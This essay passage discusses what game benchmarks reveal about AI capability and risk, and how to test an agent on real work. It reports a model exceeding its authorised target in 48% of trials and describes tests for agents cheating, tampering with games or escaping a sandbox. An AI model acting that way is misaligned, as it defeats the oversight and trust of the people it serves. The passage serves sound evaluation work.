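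### When the unfamiliar becomes familiar

A test of unfamiliar problems loses its value if developers train their models on similar ones. The foundation thinks this happened to its two earlier tests, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the test's number code, although the prompt hadn't included the code or the name of the test.

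The same could be happening with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it worked out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a more unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his results what Anthropic trained it on.

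Suppose that, in the Bayesian example, training on similar games raised the chance of success to 80% for a system that is good at real-world strategy and to 60% for one that isn't. Success would then raise the assessor's estimate only from 10% to 13%. She therefore needs to know how the system was trained as well as its score, but companies rarely publish enough for her to find out.

A chess tournament between models ranks them but doesn't show how strong any of them is, so the best one could still be a mediocre player. For example, eight models played fast chess against one another on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where general models compete. For ChessArena, Liu and colleagues used an outside comparison. None of their 13 models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at about the level of an average person online.

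Good chess play would leave an assessor unsure how much a language model had worked out for itself, because its training text covers openings and tactics. ChessArena argues that chess has too many positions for models to have memorised the answers, but that doesn't make the game unfamiliar to them.

### Inferring too much from a specialist's record

A specialized program's record at a game is not evidence of general ability or of danger, even if the program has beaten every human player. An assessor can check what a Go engine is able to do beyond Go, without playing a game, by looking at what it receives as input and what it can output. Even within Go, the record describes the program's usual strength and doesn't rule out serious blunders, as some opponents showed by beating KataGo.

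Go and chess programs show that machines can exceed the best human performance at a difficult mental task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Deep Blue and the Go and shogi programs to support its claim that AI has far outperformed people at several tasks. It would be unwise to plan on the assumption that AI will stop improving at human level.

The same paper notes that many of these systems work very differently from people. A method that depends on exact rules and millions of practice games may not work for diplomacy or running a company, so superhuman chess doesn't show when, or whether, superhuman diplomacy will follow.

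A game result doesn't show how large an advantage superhuman ability would bring. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates AlphaZero's Elo rating at 3,500 and a grandmaster's at 2,500. That 1,000-point gap means AlphaZero should get about 99.7% of the points in games between them. The post estimates that playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1,500. The grandmaster would then have an equally large advantage, because AlphaZero's greater skill would not make up for the missing queen.

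That estimate is rough, and a program designed to exploit human mistakes might do better. A reply to the post says that comparing several games changes the lesson. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can't beat a careful child, because the game leaves no room for further skill. Chess leaves much more room, and Go leaves more still. If the trend continues, superior ability might count for more in the real world than in chess. But the world may be too unpredictable for this, as Barak and Edelman argue, and results from board games can't settle the matter.

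### Inferring too much from poor play

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a general model's poor play that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 both scandalously bad and scandalously good. He wondered how a model that worked on research mathematics could fail at games most people can play. He didn't conclude that the model was harmless, and he expected models to master the test by the end of the year. But a reader who saw only the score could easily have dismissed Sol.

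Much of Sol's difficulty came from the harness, and a bad harness can make a failure almost uninformative. In the Bayesian example, with a good harness, systems that are good at real-world strategy fail at unfamiliar games 40% of the time and other systems fail 90% of the time. A failure therefore lowers the estimated probability that a system is good at real-world strategy from 10% to about 5%. If a bad harness raises the failure rates to 85% and 95%, a failure lowers the estimate only to 9%.

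Models also lose for reasons unrelated to strategy. Some models on ChessArena did worse than a player that played random legal moves, mainly because they failed to give a legal move in the required form and forfeited the game. That is a weakness, but a different prompt or a little more training might fix it.

Even a model that is truly bad at games may be good at something more important. Sol scored 7.8% on puzzle games, but OpenAI says that it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a later test, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Nobody could have predicted either result from the game score.

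Poor play can even make trouble more likely, because a model that can't win legally has more reason to tamper with the game.

### What to measure directly

An assessor can avoid most of these inferences by testing the system on the work it will do. Suppose a shipping company wants an AI agent to negotiate contracts with ports. The agent can read email, edit the company's files and send offers.

The company should first measure how well the agent negotiates. It could give the agent and experienced employees the same practice cases, with people playing the ports' representatives, and compare the contracts they get. Some cases should differ from anything in the agent's training, such as a strike during the talks. Morris and colleagues recommend tests based on real tasks that people value, even when they are harder to score automatically. A Go rating is much easier to obtain, but the company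 could not use it to predict which contracts the agent would get.

The assessor should then find out what the agent knows about its surroundings, such as where the company stores competing bids, who checks the agent's work and how the company calculates the agent's performance score. Testers can ask the agent to predict what would happen if it changed a particular file. For AlphaZero, reading a description of the input would be enough.

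The company also needs to find out what the agent can do, which may be more than anyone intended. Testers should start with the list of permissions and then try the actions themselves, because permission to edit one folder may turn out to include the folder with the performance scores. They should also count indirect actions, since an agent that can only send email can still persuade an employee to change a file. ARC-AGI-3 can't show any of this because it gives every model the same few moves.

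Finally, testers should check whether the agent cheats when it can. They could leave a rival port's confidential bid where the agent can read it, tell the agent not to use it, and set a price target the agent can't reach honestly. An easy target would be a poor test because the agent would have little reason to cheat. When Astra played ARC-AGI-3 in a sandbox where it could run its own code, ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out. That is mildly reassuring, but Astra was already very good at the games, so it may have had little reason to try.

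After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a more demanding test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures for one kind of task, and a model that passes may still overstep in another setting.

The number of trials also matters. If an agent never takes the shortcut in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 100 clean trials, the shipping company's agent might still cheat in 3% of negotiations. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean trials, and the limit would apply only to negotiations like the ones it had tested.
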